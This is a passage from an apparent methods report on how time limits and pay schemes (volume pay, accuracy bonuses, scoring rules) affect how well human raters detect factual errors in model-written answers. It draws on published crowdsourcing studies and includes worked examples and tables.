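The question-answering models were versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to newer systems. More generally, a time cap that works for one model's answers may be too short for the next model's. A project that changes the model but keeps the cap should measure its raters' detection rate again.

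Web searches can also mislead a rater who has plenty of time. Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, asked people to judge recent or older news articles and had some of them search the web first. Across five experiments, people who searched were more likely to believe false articles. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. On some subjects reliable publishers have written little, and most search results may repeat the false story.

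The same thing could happen to a rater who pastes a model's false sentence into a search engine and finds pages that use the same wording. A rater who would stay in doubt after thirty seconds might find three such pages in ten minutes and confidently mark the sentence as true. This is less likely for a biographical date that many good sources record than for an obscure rumor or a recent event. Professional raters may also search more skillfully than members of the public. Still, extra time will do more good if raters know how to look for evidence against a claim and recognize pages that copy one another.

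### Why the cap should depend on the length of the answer

Giving every item the same time limit leaves raters less time per claim when an answer is long. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated how well people find errors in answers of different lengths. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 model-written answers to reasoning questions, with no time limit. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. In seven of them, the researchers had planted an error by changing the final conclusion and leaving the reasoning before it intact.

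| Length of answer | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 20% |

In Friedman and colleagues' statistical model, people were best at judging answers of medium length. With short answers, the estimated rejection rate was slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so people could not tell them apart. From medium to long answers, the estimated detection rate for wrong answers fell by 23 points while the false alarm rate hardly changed, so *d′* dropped from about 1.0 to 0.3.

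These numbers are weak evidence. There were only seven wrong answers across three lengths, so if the researchers spread them evenly, each length had two or three, and a single unusually hard question could account for much of the difference. The 95% intervals are also wide, at 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. And the questions tested logic, so participants did not need to look anything up.

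Friedman and colleagues also note that longer answers took more time and effort to read, so they could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time or tiredness. Their results therefore don't prove that a longer time limit would restore error detection on long answers. But they suggest that long answers are harder to check even without a time limit, and a fixed limit adds a second difficulty.

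Simple arithmetic makes a stronger case. If an answer has *w* words and *k* claims to check, the time a rater needs is roughly

*T* = *w* / *v* + *k* × *s*,

where *v* is reading speed in words per minute and *s* is the number of minutes it takes to check one claim. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so both parts of the sum grow with the length of the text. The table below applies some of the caps that Google's raters have described to two invented answers, assuming a reading speed of 240 words a minute. It shows how much time is left for each claim once the rater has read the answer.

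| Time cap | 120 words, 4 claims | 480 words, 16 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 38 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes 23 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes 38 seconds | 49 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 7 minutes 23 seconds | 1 minute 45 seconds |

A 15-minute cap looks generous for the short answer, but it leaves less than a minute per claim for the long one. That is enough time to run a search and glance at the results, but seldom enough to read a source. Even with 30 minutes, a rater checking the long answer has less time per claim than the raters in Google DeepMind's first round spent on one sentence, and a quarter of those first-round verdicts were wrong.

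Raters under time pressure have to guess which claims are worth checking. They can skim claims they know to be true and concentrate on names, dates and figures, but convincing errors are the most likely to escape a quick look. A project can avoid this by setting the time limit according to the number of claims, or by keeping the same limit and giving each rater only part of the answer to check. Jain and colleagues had raters judge single sentences because they found it easier to collect good labels for these than for whole answers. When the surrounding answer is long, even the limit for one sentence should include extra time for reading the context.

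## Finding where extra time stops helping

Zhi and colleagues tested only two time limits. To find out how much time is enough, a project has to test several and plot raters' error rate against the time allowed per item, which gives an error-time curve. The error rate usually falls steeply at first and then levels off, and there is little reason to pay for more time beyond that point.

Nobody appears to have published a curve of error rate against time spent for factuality ratings of model answers. The closest studies tested one or two time limits, or compared groups that differed in experience as well as speed. A project that wants to know when extra time stops reducing its own raters' errors will have to measure it.

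### How the method works

In *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015) tried to measure the effort small online jobs take, so that people could price them fairly. They tested ten kinds of task, including labelling an image, adding numbers, finding a spelling error and searching the web for an answer. Each worker did a task under seven different time limits, in random order, and also without a limit. The page stopped accepting input when the time ran out. They compared the answers with known correct ones and fitted an S-shaped curve to the error rates. In one example, workers had a 95% chance of giving a wrong or unfinished answer after one second, and a 10% chance after about two and a half seconds.

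Cheng and colleagues reduced each curve to a single number in two ways: the time at which the error rate falls to 10%, and the area under the curve after rescaling the error rates to run from 0 to 1. Neither works well for fact-checking. If raters miss 20% of errors however long they have, their miss rate never falls to 10%. The area measures only relative improvement, so, as Cheng and colleagues point out, it is small for a task that is hard at every time limit. A fact-checking project should keep the whole curve and not rescale the error rates.

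Cheng and colleagues also drew curves without known answers. They counted a worker's answer as correct if the worker gave the same answer again with no time limit. For labelling images, this method ranked the tasks in the same order as the known answers had. It would be misleading for fact-checking, because a rater who trusted the same unreliable page twice would be counted as correct. A pilot for factuality ratings therefore still needs items with known answers.

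### Running a pilot

A project can measure its own curve as follows:

1. Choose at least five time caps, from one that is clearly too short to one that is longer than anyone should need. For single sentences, these could be 2, 4, 7, 10 and 20 minutes.
2. Prepare known-answer items, some with planted errors and some without, that resemble the real work.
3. Assign the caps at random, so that each item appears under every cap but no rater sees an item twice.
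4. Keep the hourly pay, instructions and search tools the same under every cap.
5. When the time runs out, save whatever verdict the rater has selected. Count a blank on a false statement as a miss, and report the number of blanks.
6. Plot the detection rate and the false alarm rate at each cap.

Random assignment prevents the harder items or the better raters from ending up under the longer caps. Paying by the hour matters because a fixed payment per item would pay more per hour under the short caps, which might change how raters work for reasons unrelated to time. Raters also need a few practice items under each cap, or they will still be learning the task when the measurements begin.

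Each rater can work under all the time caps, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so that differences between raters largely cancel out. But a rater who has just done ten hurried items may rush the next one too. Shuffling the order spreads this effect across the caps but also makes differences between the caps harder to detect. Short blocks of items under the same cap, with the blocks in random order, are probably a reasonable compromise.

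The analysis should group ratings by the time cap the rater was given, not the time the rater used. A verdict submitted after three minutes under a ten-minute cap belongs with the ten-minute results. Moving it to a three-minute group would undo the random assignment, because raters tend to finish early on easy items. The time used is worth recording separately.

False alarms matter especially at the shortest caps. A rater who has no time to check anything and flips a coin will catch half of the errors but also flag half of the true statements. At longer caps, *d′* shows whether the extra minutes help raters tell true statements from false ones. Suppose detection rises from 69% to 76% between two caps. If false alarms stay at 5%, *d′* rises from 2.15 to 2.35. If they rise from 5% to 8%, *d′* falls slightly, to 2.11.

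Cheng and colleagues recommended at least seven time limits and ten workers, which cost them less than $5 for a task priced at two cents. Fact-checking takes far more work. A pilot with 200 altered and 200 unaltered items at each of the five caps suggested above could take up to about 290 hours of rating. A smaller pilot can still show where the curve is steep, but only roughly where it levels off.

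### A worked example

Suppose that the results of a pilot fit this invented formula, where *t* is the cap in minutes and is at least 1:

detection = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−(*t* − 1)/3)).

The 0.8 is the largest share of errors that raters can find, so they will miss at least 20% however long they have. The 1 is the minute they spend reading the answer and its context, during which they find nothing. The 3 sets how quickly they approach the maximum. In every three minutes of checking, they catch about 63% of the errors they could still find.

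| Cap | Detection rate | Gain over the previous cap | Gain per extra minute at this point | Ratings needed per cap to confirm the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 51% | – | 9.8 points | – |
| 7 minutes | 69% | 19 points | 3.6 points | 105 |
| 10 minutes | 76% | 7 points | 1.3 points | 660 |
| 13 minutes | 79% | 3 points | 0.5 points | 4,300 |

Each further three minutes buys a little over a third as much as the three before. A project can turn this into a stopping rule by deciding, before it sees any results, the smallest gain that would justify another minute. If that gain is *g*, the cap should be

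*t* = 1 + 3 × ln(0.8 / (3*g*)).

For a minimum gain of two percentage points per minute, *g* is 0.02 and the cap is 8.8 minutes. Lowering the minimum to one point raises the cap to 10.9 minutes. The right minimum depends on how much a minute of a rater's time costs and how much harm a missed error does.

The last column of the table gives the number of ratings of planted errors that a project needs under each of two neighboring caps to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, assuming the ratings are independent. About a hundred are enough to detect the gain from four minutes to seven, but detecting the last small gain takes thousands. A pilot will therefore often miss a real difference between 10 and 13 minutes, so stopping at the first non-significant step tends to set the cap too low. It is better to fit one curve to the results from all the caps and apply the stopping rule to that curve.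 Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the raters shows how much the resulting cap could vary.

The formula's predicted detection rate can only rise as the time cap gets longer, but actual detection may fall if raters get tired or find pages that repeat the false claim. If detection at the longest cap is clearly lower than at the one before, the project should use a different formula or read the best cap directly from the graph.

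### Why work logs are a poor substitute

Rating platforms usually record how long each item took, but comparing the quick ratings with the slow ones is a poor substitute for the pilot, because raters spend longer on harder items and also get more of them wrong. The invented log below covers 200 ratings of false statements, half of them easy to check and half hard.

| | Quick ratings | Slow ratings |
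|---|---|---|
| Easy errors caught | 68 of 80 (85%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard errors caught | 6 of 20 (30%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| All errors caught | 74 of 100 (74%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Slow ratings are better for both kinds of error, but they look 19 points worse overall because most of them are on hard items. Anyone who used the bottom row to set a time limit would wrongly conclude that raters should work faster.

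Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, examined a task in which workers decided whether a web address matched a name from a news article. Very fast and very slow judgments were less accurate than those in between. The best range was 80 to 1,500 seconds for American workers and 80 to 600 seconds for Indian workers. The clock ran from when a worker accepted the task until they submitted an answer, so some of the slowest workers may have left the page open while doing something else.

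Venanzi and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared time with accuracy separately for each of the 13 items that had enough judgments. Slower workers did significantly better on three items and significantly worse on two, and the other eight showed no clear relationship. The right link for "Switzerland" was obvious, and the Indian workers' best judgments on it took only 5 to 20 seconds, far below the best range for the whole set. "Southern Avenue" was ambiguous, and a worker might have had to open the page. The result for each item is uncertain because it rests on so few judgments, but together the results make it unlikely that one range of times suits every item.

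Logged times can also be longer than a task requires. In Cheng and colleagues' spelling task, workers took 10.9 seconds on average when they had no limit. Under time limits, 5.5 seconds was enough to bring the error rate down to 10%.

*Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) compared workers instead of items. Workers watched short videos of household activities and ticked the actions they saw. Those who spent longer had slightly higher recall (the share of actions present that they ticked), with a correlation of 0.23. The correlation between time and precision (the share of ticked actions that were present) was only 0.04. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that time accounted for, which was about 5% for recall and almost none for precision.

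This doesn't mean that raters can safely have less time. Workers chose their own pace, everyone had to watch the whole video, and the researchers barred some workers partly because of unusual working times, so the study doesn't show what would happen to someone cut off halfway. It is more useful for separating the fixed part of a task from the rest. Sigurdsson and colleagues found that a video took 14.1 seconds to watch, at double speed, plus 1.15 seconds for each question about it. Reading a model's answer similarly takes a fixed amount of time, so a curve measured on short answers will start too early for long ones.

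### Where curves levelled off in other tasks

Experiments that set the time are more informative than logs. In one such experiment, reported in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked online workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic and compared the results with editors' judgments. Limiting the time improved overall quality, which was highest with 25–30 seconds per document, perhaps because the limit kept workers' attention on the task. A pilot should include a cap that seems too generous, because quality may peak at a shorter one.

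Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) tested a much faster pace in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*. Workers watched a rapid stream of items and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. A program then adjusted for reaction times and combined the key presses of several workers. The researchers compared the results with majority votes of three people who worked at their own pace.

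| Task | Time per item, own pace | Time per item, rapid | Recall, own pace | Recall, rapid | Precision, own pace | Precision, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding things in images | 1.7 s | 0.1 s | 96% | 81% | 97% | 97% |
| Finding positive tweets | 4.25 s | 0.25 s | 97% | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Finding synonyms | 6.23 s | 0.6 s | 94% | 86% | 89% | 88% |
| Finding articles on a topic | 14.33 s | 2 s | 94% | 81% | 96% | 95% |

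People missed more when they hurried, but the items they picked out were about as likely to be right as before. This is partly because Krishna and colleagues sped up the stream only as far as precision allowed. Even so, reviewing only the statements raters flagged would not reveal that a time limit was too short, because nearly all the flags could be correct while raters missed a fifth of the errors.

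Workers found it much harder to react to images without a dog. At a tenth of a second per image, recall was 31%, compared with 94% for images with a dog, and it reached 90% only at half a second per image. The researchers suggest that people can notice a dog at once but have to scan the whole picture to make sure there isn't one. Fact-checkers have a similar problem with claims that a model has made up. They can confirm a true claim with a single good page, but there may be no single page that contradicts an invented one, so they have to keep looking before concluding that the support isn't there.

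None of these times can be used as a cap for web-based fact-checking. The workers had everything they needed on the screen, so their curves levelled off once they had taken it in. A fact-checker first has to find the evidence, and each new search or page is another chance to find it. Fact-checking probably has a curve of the same general shape and the same risk that short limits mainly increase misses, but the number of minutes has to come from the fact-checking task itself.

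### What sets the ceiling

In the worked example, raters never catch more than 80% of errors. The cause of this ceiling determines whether anything other than more time would help, such as adding a second rater. Sigurdsson and colleagues estimated the recall of several workers by assuming that each misses things independently. On that assumption, two raters who each catch 51% of errors in four minutes would together catch 76%. But if there is a fifth of the errors that neither rater can catch, they catch only 69% together, the same as one rater in seven minutes, and they produce more false alarms.

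One reason extra time stops helping is that raters lack expertise in the subject. In *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2023) had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, then gave the questions to highly skilled people from other fields. These non-experts could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, yet got only 34% right, when guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Experts in the subject scored 65%. If everyone guessed when they didn't know, the non-experts knew the answer to about 12% of the questions and the experts to about 53%.

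The people who wrote these questions were trying to defeat web search, and solving a problem is harder than checking a date, so the ceiling should be much higher for ordinary errors in names and numbers. But giving a rater from the wrong field half an hour instead of ten minutes to check a technical claim may help very little. Assigning claims to people who know the subject is more promising, although the specialists in *DeepFact* still missed at least a quarter of the planted errors when they worked unaided.

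Extra time doesn't help when raters can't get the evidence they need. The page that contradicts a claim may be behind a paywall or in a language the rater doesn't read, or it may not exist. A pilot with planted errors tends to hide this problem, because whoever planted each error started from a source that gives the correct fact. Errors that models make by themselves may have no such source, so raters can probably catch a smaller share of them, however much time they have.

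Other errors look so convincing that raters stop checking before their time is up. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to competition-level maths problems were correct. Each student judged 16 answers, half of them wrong, without a calculator, notes or web access. A timer turned red after three minutes, and after four minutes the platform submitted whatever the student had selected. Students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation.

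The students seem to have left much of the time unused. Sessions averaged 27.2 minutes for 17 items, including an attention check and the time students spent rating their own confidence. That is an average of at most 1.6 minutes per item, and even the slowest student averaged less than 2.5 minutes. The platform logged how long each judgment took, but Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy by response time, so the study provides no error-time curve. Some students may have run out of time on individual problems, but a longer limit would probably not have changed most of the wrong verdicts, because the students had already made up their minds.

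After a pilot, a project can find out which of these causes matters most by showing its raters the page that contradicts each false claim they missed under the longest time limit. If a rater reads the page and still thinks the claim is true, the rater probably lacks the knowledge to judge it. If the rater sees the error immediately, the problem was finding the page, and the search history will show whether the rater looked for it and failed or never looked. Better search training or access to paid sources could help raters who looked, but those who stopped after two of the ten minutes allowed need a reason to keep searching.

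## Paying for accuracy rather than volume

The way raters are paid can encourage them to keep searching or to stop early. No published experiment appears to compare volume pay with accuracy pay for checking model answers. The closest one added an accuracy bonus to an hourly wage, and the bonus did little to improve overall accuracy.

### What an extra minute is worth to a rater

The main difference between pay schemes is what an extra minute on an item does to the rater's earnings.

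| Scheme | Effect of an extra minute on earnings |
|---|---|
| Volume pay | The rater loses what that minute would have earned on the next item |
| Volume pay with a cutoff | The same up to the time cap, after which the rater loses the whole payment |
| Hourly pay | None |
| Hourly pay with an accuracy bonus | The rater gains the bonus multiplied by the added chance of winning it |

Volume pay can make people much more productive. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) cites Lazear's study of an auto-glass company whose workers performed significantly better once it paid them per unit installed instead of per hour. But poor work is easier to detect in windshield installation, where a bad fit soon leaks, than in fact-checking, where nobody may ever notice an error that a rater missed.

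An accuracy bonus has to be very large to outweigh volume pay. Suppose a project pays $1 per item and a rater spends four minutes on each, earning $15 an hour. Spending a fifth minute on each of 100 items would cost the rater $25 in lost earnings. On the invented detection curve in the previous section, that minute raises the detection rate from 51% to 59%. If 20 of the 100 statements are false, the rater catches about 1.7 more errors, so the project would have to pay about $15 per caught error just to cover the loss. But the project can only pay for errors it already knows about. If one false statement in ten is a known-answer item, the bonus for catching each of these has to be about $150.

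Raters paid by the hour lose no money by spending a fifth minute on an answer, so a much smaller bonus could be enough to persuade them to make the effort. The drawback is that they earn as much for an idle minute as for a careful one. Hourly pay also becomes something like volume pay when raters who miss a pace target lose their work.

Paying nothing for tasks that exceed a time limit is harsher than ordinary volume pay. In 2026 the news site bianet interviewed a pseudonymous freelance communications expert who had worked on a leading AI lab's project through a company that recruits skilled contractors. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and contractors got no pay for tasks that overran. Meanwhile, the project's workforce tripled. She had been billing twenty hours a week, but billed only three hours in her last two weeks. This is one person's account,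 and the article does not say whether her tasks involved checking facts.

Paying fact-checkers only if they finish on time would do most harm just before the deadline. Suppose a task pays $5 only if the rater finishes within ten minutes, and after nine and a half minutes the rater finds a page that may contradict the claim. The rater can answer "true" and collect $5, or read the page and risk getting nothing. When tasks are scarce, raters have another reason to hurry, because the next task goes to whoever is free to claim it.

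### The bonus at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. One bonus group worked unaided, another saw the AI fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, and a third also saw its reasoning and verdicts. The researchers compared each group with similar raters who had no bonus. Nobody took part in more than one group, but the two aided bonus groups worked a week later than the others.

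The results for unaided raters, on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, were as follows:

| Sentences | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All 280 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Those the AI got right | 71.3% | about 70% (calculated from the other figures) |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = .302). It is also unclear whether overall accuracy was higher with or without the bonus, because a figure caption in the same paper gives the accuracy without a bonus as 69.3%. In the two groups with AI help, accuracy was slightly lower with the bonus than without it.

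The gain on sentences the AI got wrong is more interesting. These raters never saw the AI's verdicts, so the split only separates harder sentences from easier ones. A bonus may have helped people most where a quick look wasn't enough. But the result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = .049) and was one of many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The bonus did not make raters more resistant to bad advice. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. The bonus slowed raters by about the same amount whatever help they had. They apparently tried harder without becoming more accurate overall.

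The terms of the bonus may have made it less effective. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching 80% accuracy over six ratings, but only a 16% chance over fourteen, which was about an hour's work. So many raters could earn the bonus only by luck, and it favored people who rated few sentences.

The experiment's main limitation is that it only compared hourly pay with and without a bonus. Everyone earned the same basic wage no matter how few sentences they rated, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a project stopped paying by the item. That change could matter more, because paying by the item gives raters a reason to rush that these raters did not have.

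Jain and colleagues had expected a bonus to reduce reliance on wrong advice because of an earlier experiment with mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 114 people to find the exits of difficult mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each person earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. People accepted wrong suggestions less often at the higher rate.

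Several things could explain the different outcome. Anyone who doubts the AI's exit can trace the path on the screen and be certain of the answer, while a fact-checker may search for ten minutes and still be unsure. The maze bonus also paid for each correct answer, so no one could fall just short of a threshold and get nothing. Finally, the bonus was compared with a payment of one cent, which may itself have put people off. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly for a tiny bonus than for none.

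### When a bonus improves the work

Experiments by Ho and colleagues suggest that bonuses raise quality only on tasks where people do better by trying harder. The researchers gave online workers four tasks, each with a base payment of $0.50, and offered some workers another $1 for good work. They used time as a rough measure of effort and checked whether workers without a bonus did better if they took longer.

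| Task | Did slower workers do better? | Did the bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | Yes, by 0.42 typos per extra minute | Yes, by 1.3 typos |
| Telling identical pairs of images from slightly different ones | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per extra minute | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | Hardly; workers already got 95% of the words right |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No | No, although workers got only 75% of the words right |

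The last two tasks show two reasons a bonus can fail. Accuracy had little room to improve in the handwriting task. It had plenty in the speech task, but an extra dollar probably won't help people who cannot make out a word.

Ho and colleagues describe a worker's choice with a simple formula. The worker picks the quality *q* that maximizes

*p* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*),

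where *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus, *c* is the cost of the effort, and the two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about getting paid. A larger bonus changes nothing if the worker believes that extra effort won't make it more likely.

Finding typos is the closest of the four tasks to fact-checking, since the errors are scattered through text that is mostly correct. Ho and colleagues report only how many real typos people found, so it isn't clear whether the bonus produced more false alarms. A wrong date that a second search would reveal is probably much like a typo, while a technical claim outside the rater's field is more like the accented speech.

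Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether raters who spend longer are more accurate. Those raters may also be more skilled, so randomly assigning time limits gives a more reliable answer. If the error rate is still falling at the point where raters usually stop, a bonus could improve accuracy by encouraging them to spend longer.

Other experiments mostly fit this explanation. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 people judge whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. Half could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. Those offered the bonus were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the others, and spent 27% longer on each image. When the researchers looked at each type of instruction separately,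 the bonus made a significant difference only for people given clear rules.

The rules themselves had a much larger effect. People who had them were 85.6% accurate, compared with 74.9% for people who knew only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. This gap exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers used the same rules to decide the correct answers. For example, a ramp without a handrail counted as inaccessible, but only the clear rules mentioned handrails. The example also shows why a bonus cannot make up for vague instructions, since the other annotators could not have learned about the handrail requirement by being more careful.

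A much larger experiment found that a bonus for the most accurate raters had no meaningful effect on accuracy, missed errors or false alarms. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Half could win £0.75, on top of a base payment of £1.95, by being among the most accurate 10%.

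Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus was too small or seemed unattainable, or that people were already doing their best. The results partly support the last explanation, since annotators caught 82% of garbled numbers but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the definitions. The bonus was also worth only 7.5 pence to the average participant, which can't have helped.

Raising pay unconditionally has produced mixed results. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that online workers did more tasks when paid more per task, but did them no better. In the typo experiment, however, an unconditional extra $1 improved the work about as much as the bonus did. Ho and colleagues think these workers feared that the client would reject poor work and pay nothing. When they promised payment to anyone who found even one typo, workers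 without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Fixed pay can therefore act partly as accuracy pay if the client can refuse to pay. But the bonus was cheaper than paying everyone more, averaging $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50.

### Bonuses for judging news and science claims

Experiments on news and science are closer to factuality rating because participants had to decide what was true. In *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)information*, Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid Americans to correctly judge whether political headlines were true. The payments improved accuracy, mainly by making people more willing to believe true headlines that favored the opposing party.

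The payments lowered the false alarm rate but changed the detection rate much less. This is an improvement, but it won't remove many false statements from a set of gold labels. The payments worked by counteracting partisanship, which has little influence on whether someone believes that phosphorus feeds algae, so they might help less when raters check politically neutral answers.

In *Lateral Reading and Monetary Incentives to Spot Disinformation About Science* (Panizza and colleagues, 2022), 5,387 participants judged whether social media posts about science were valid and could look things up as they did so. Payment for correct answers made them more likely to check other websites and look past the top search results, and it improved their accuracy. A pop-up recommending these techniques helped when people did not know the source, and payment and the pop-up together worked better than either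 alone.

This is the best evidence that accuracy pay can make people search more thoroughly. But the participants were members of the public browsing a simulated news feed, who had little reason to check anything until they were paid to. A bonus has less effect on raters because checking statements is already their job. The benefit of combining payment with advice probably transfers more easily to raters, because even people with a reason to search need to know how to do it.

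### Setting the bonus

A bonus has to be large enough for raters to care about it. When Ho and colleagues varied the payment for finding typos, a five-cent bonus on top of a 50-cent base made little or no difference. Across all the amounts they tried, each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found, though the benefit tapered off as the bonus grew. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes and found little variation in quality, which may be because their bonuses were only three cents on top of a 30-cent base.

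The effect of a bonus also depends on the standard a rater must reach to earn it. A bonus for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found improved the work, and a 25% threshold worked nearly as well. A 100% threshold did not significantly improve the work, perhaps because some workers gave up.

For fact-checking, a bonus threshold based on plain accuracy can be worse than having no threshold. If 85% of the statements are true, a rater who marks everything true is right 85% of the time and beats an 80% threshold without checking anything. If the project scores ten randomly chosen verdicts and requires eight to be right, this rater has an 82% chance of the bonus. A careful rater who catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of true statements has a 95% chance. With a $3 bonus, the careful rater's extra work raises the expected bonus by only about 39 cents.

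Altering half of the known-answer items to make them false would solve this, because a rater who marked everything true would score 50% on them. If most of the items were false, as with the hidden items in *DeepFact*, a rater could pass by marking everything false.

A drawback of balanced items is that they reward raters for flagging statements that are probably true. If half the scored items are false but only 15% of ordinary statements are, the scoring gives caught errors far more weight than they have in the ordinary work. Raters then score best by flagging any statement with more than a 15% chance of being false, so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. This may suit a project that sends flagged statements to a second rater. Otherwise, the project can set separate requirements for the detection rate and the false alarm rate, or deduct money for each false alarm.

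Fixed thresholds can also let good annotators ease off. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how annotators respond when hidden known-answer items decide a bonus. More items make the test more precise, which makes it safer for good annotators to put in less effort. The table below shows the chance of passing at a threshold of 80%.

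| Rater's true accuracy | Chance of passing with 20 items | Chance of passing with 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 85% | 83% | 93% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |

When a rater's accuracy slips from 90% to 85%, their chance of a bonus falls by 13 percentage points on a 20-item test but only 7 points on a 100-item test. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an annotator's effort approaches the threshold as the number of items grows. Anyone using a long test therefore has to set the threshold near the quality they want.

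A vague target can also help. Ho and colleagues told one group of workers that they needed to find five typos, and another that they needed to find 25% of the typos that other workers had found, which also came to about five. The second group found 1.9 more typos on average, perhaps because they could not tell when they had done enough.

A graded bonus, such as a payment for every correct known-answer item, avoids a threshold. It gives weak raters something to gain and strong raters a reason to continue, and it prevents one unlucky verdict from costing a rater an hour's pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to incentives in studies of how people make decisions with AI, lists both threshold and graded bonuses and recommends a pilot to see how participants respond.

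The scored items must look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu and colleagues compared realistic test items with obvious ones that contained an instruction to choose a particular option. Performance on the realistic items better predicted how accurately people did the rest of the job.

### Paying for honest confidence

A project may also want to know how sure raters are, so that it can recheck doubtful verdicts. But if the bonus depends on stated confidence, it can reward exaggeration. Wen and colleagues asked students to judge model-written programs and say how confident they were, and paid them as follows:

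| Claim | Pay if correct | Pay if wrong | Expected pay for a rater who is 55% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 | $5.40 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 | $3.10 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |

A student who was barely better than guessing still earned the most, on average, by claiming to be certain. Claiming certainty pays more on average than claiming 75% whenever the chance of being right is above one in six, so students who wanted to maximize their earnings had no reason to choose 75%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not reward students for reporting their confidence honestly. They wanted to discourage students from answering "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

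The scheme did reward accuracy, since a student who always claimed certainty earned 80 cents more per program for every ten-point gain in accuracy. Students still misjudged more programs after the researchers had trained the model to pass simple tests, which is another sign that pay cannot help raters catch errors they don't know how to find.

A payment formula that makes honesty the best policy is called a proper scoring rule. One of the simplest is the quadratic rule. The rater states a confidence *c* that the verdict is right, and the project pays

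- *B* × (1 − (1 − *c*)²) if the verdict is right
- *B* × (1 − *c*²) if it is wrong,

where *B* is the largest possible payment. If the rater's real chance of being right is *p*, the expected payment works out at

*B* × (1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *c*)²).

The last term is a penalty for misstating one's confidence, and it disappears only when *c* equals *p*. With a maximum of $4, the rater who is 55% sure can expect the following:

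| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 55% | $3.19 | $2.79 | $3.01 |
| 75% | $3.75 | $1.75 | $2.85 |
| 100% | $4.00 | $0.00 | $2.20 |

Reporting confidence honestly pays the most, but only a cent more than answering "50%". The rule also gives raters little reason to check statements. If 85% of statements are true, a rater who always answers "true, 85% confident" can expect to earn $3.49 without looking anything up, only 51 cents less than a rater with perfect knowledge.

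To strengthen the incentive, a project can subtract $3.49 from each payment and multiply the remainder by, say, five. Honest reports still pay best, because every option changes in the same way. But one wrong verdict given with full confidence now costs the rater about $17, so the project should add up payments over many items and include a basic wage to absorb losses. If it ignores negative totals, a rater whose total is already negative risks no money by exaggerating their confidence.

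People don't always respond to the formula as intended. A cautious rater may understate their confidence to avoid the worst outcomes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a related rule that paid people in lottery chances. Participants reported their beliefs less truthfully when they had full information about the payoffs. Telling raters that honest answers earn the most, and giving details to anyone who asks, may work better than putting the formula in the instructions.

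### Paying raters for agreeing with each other

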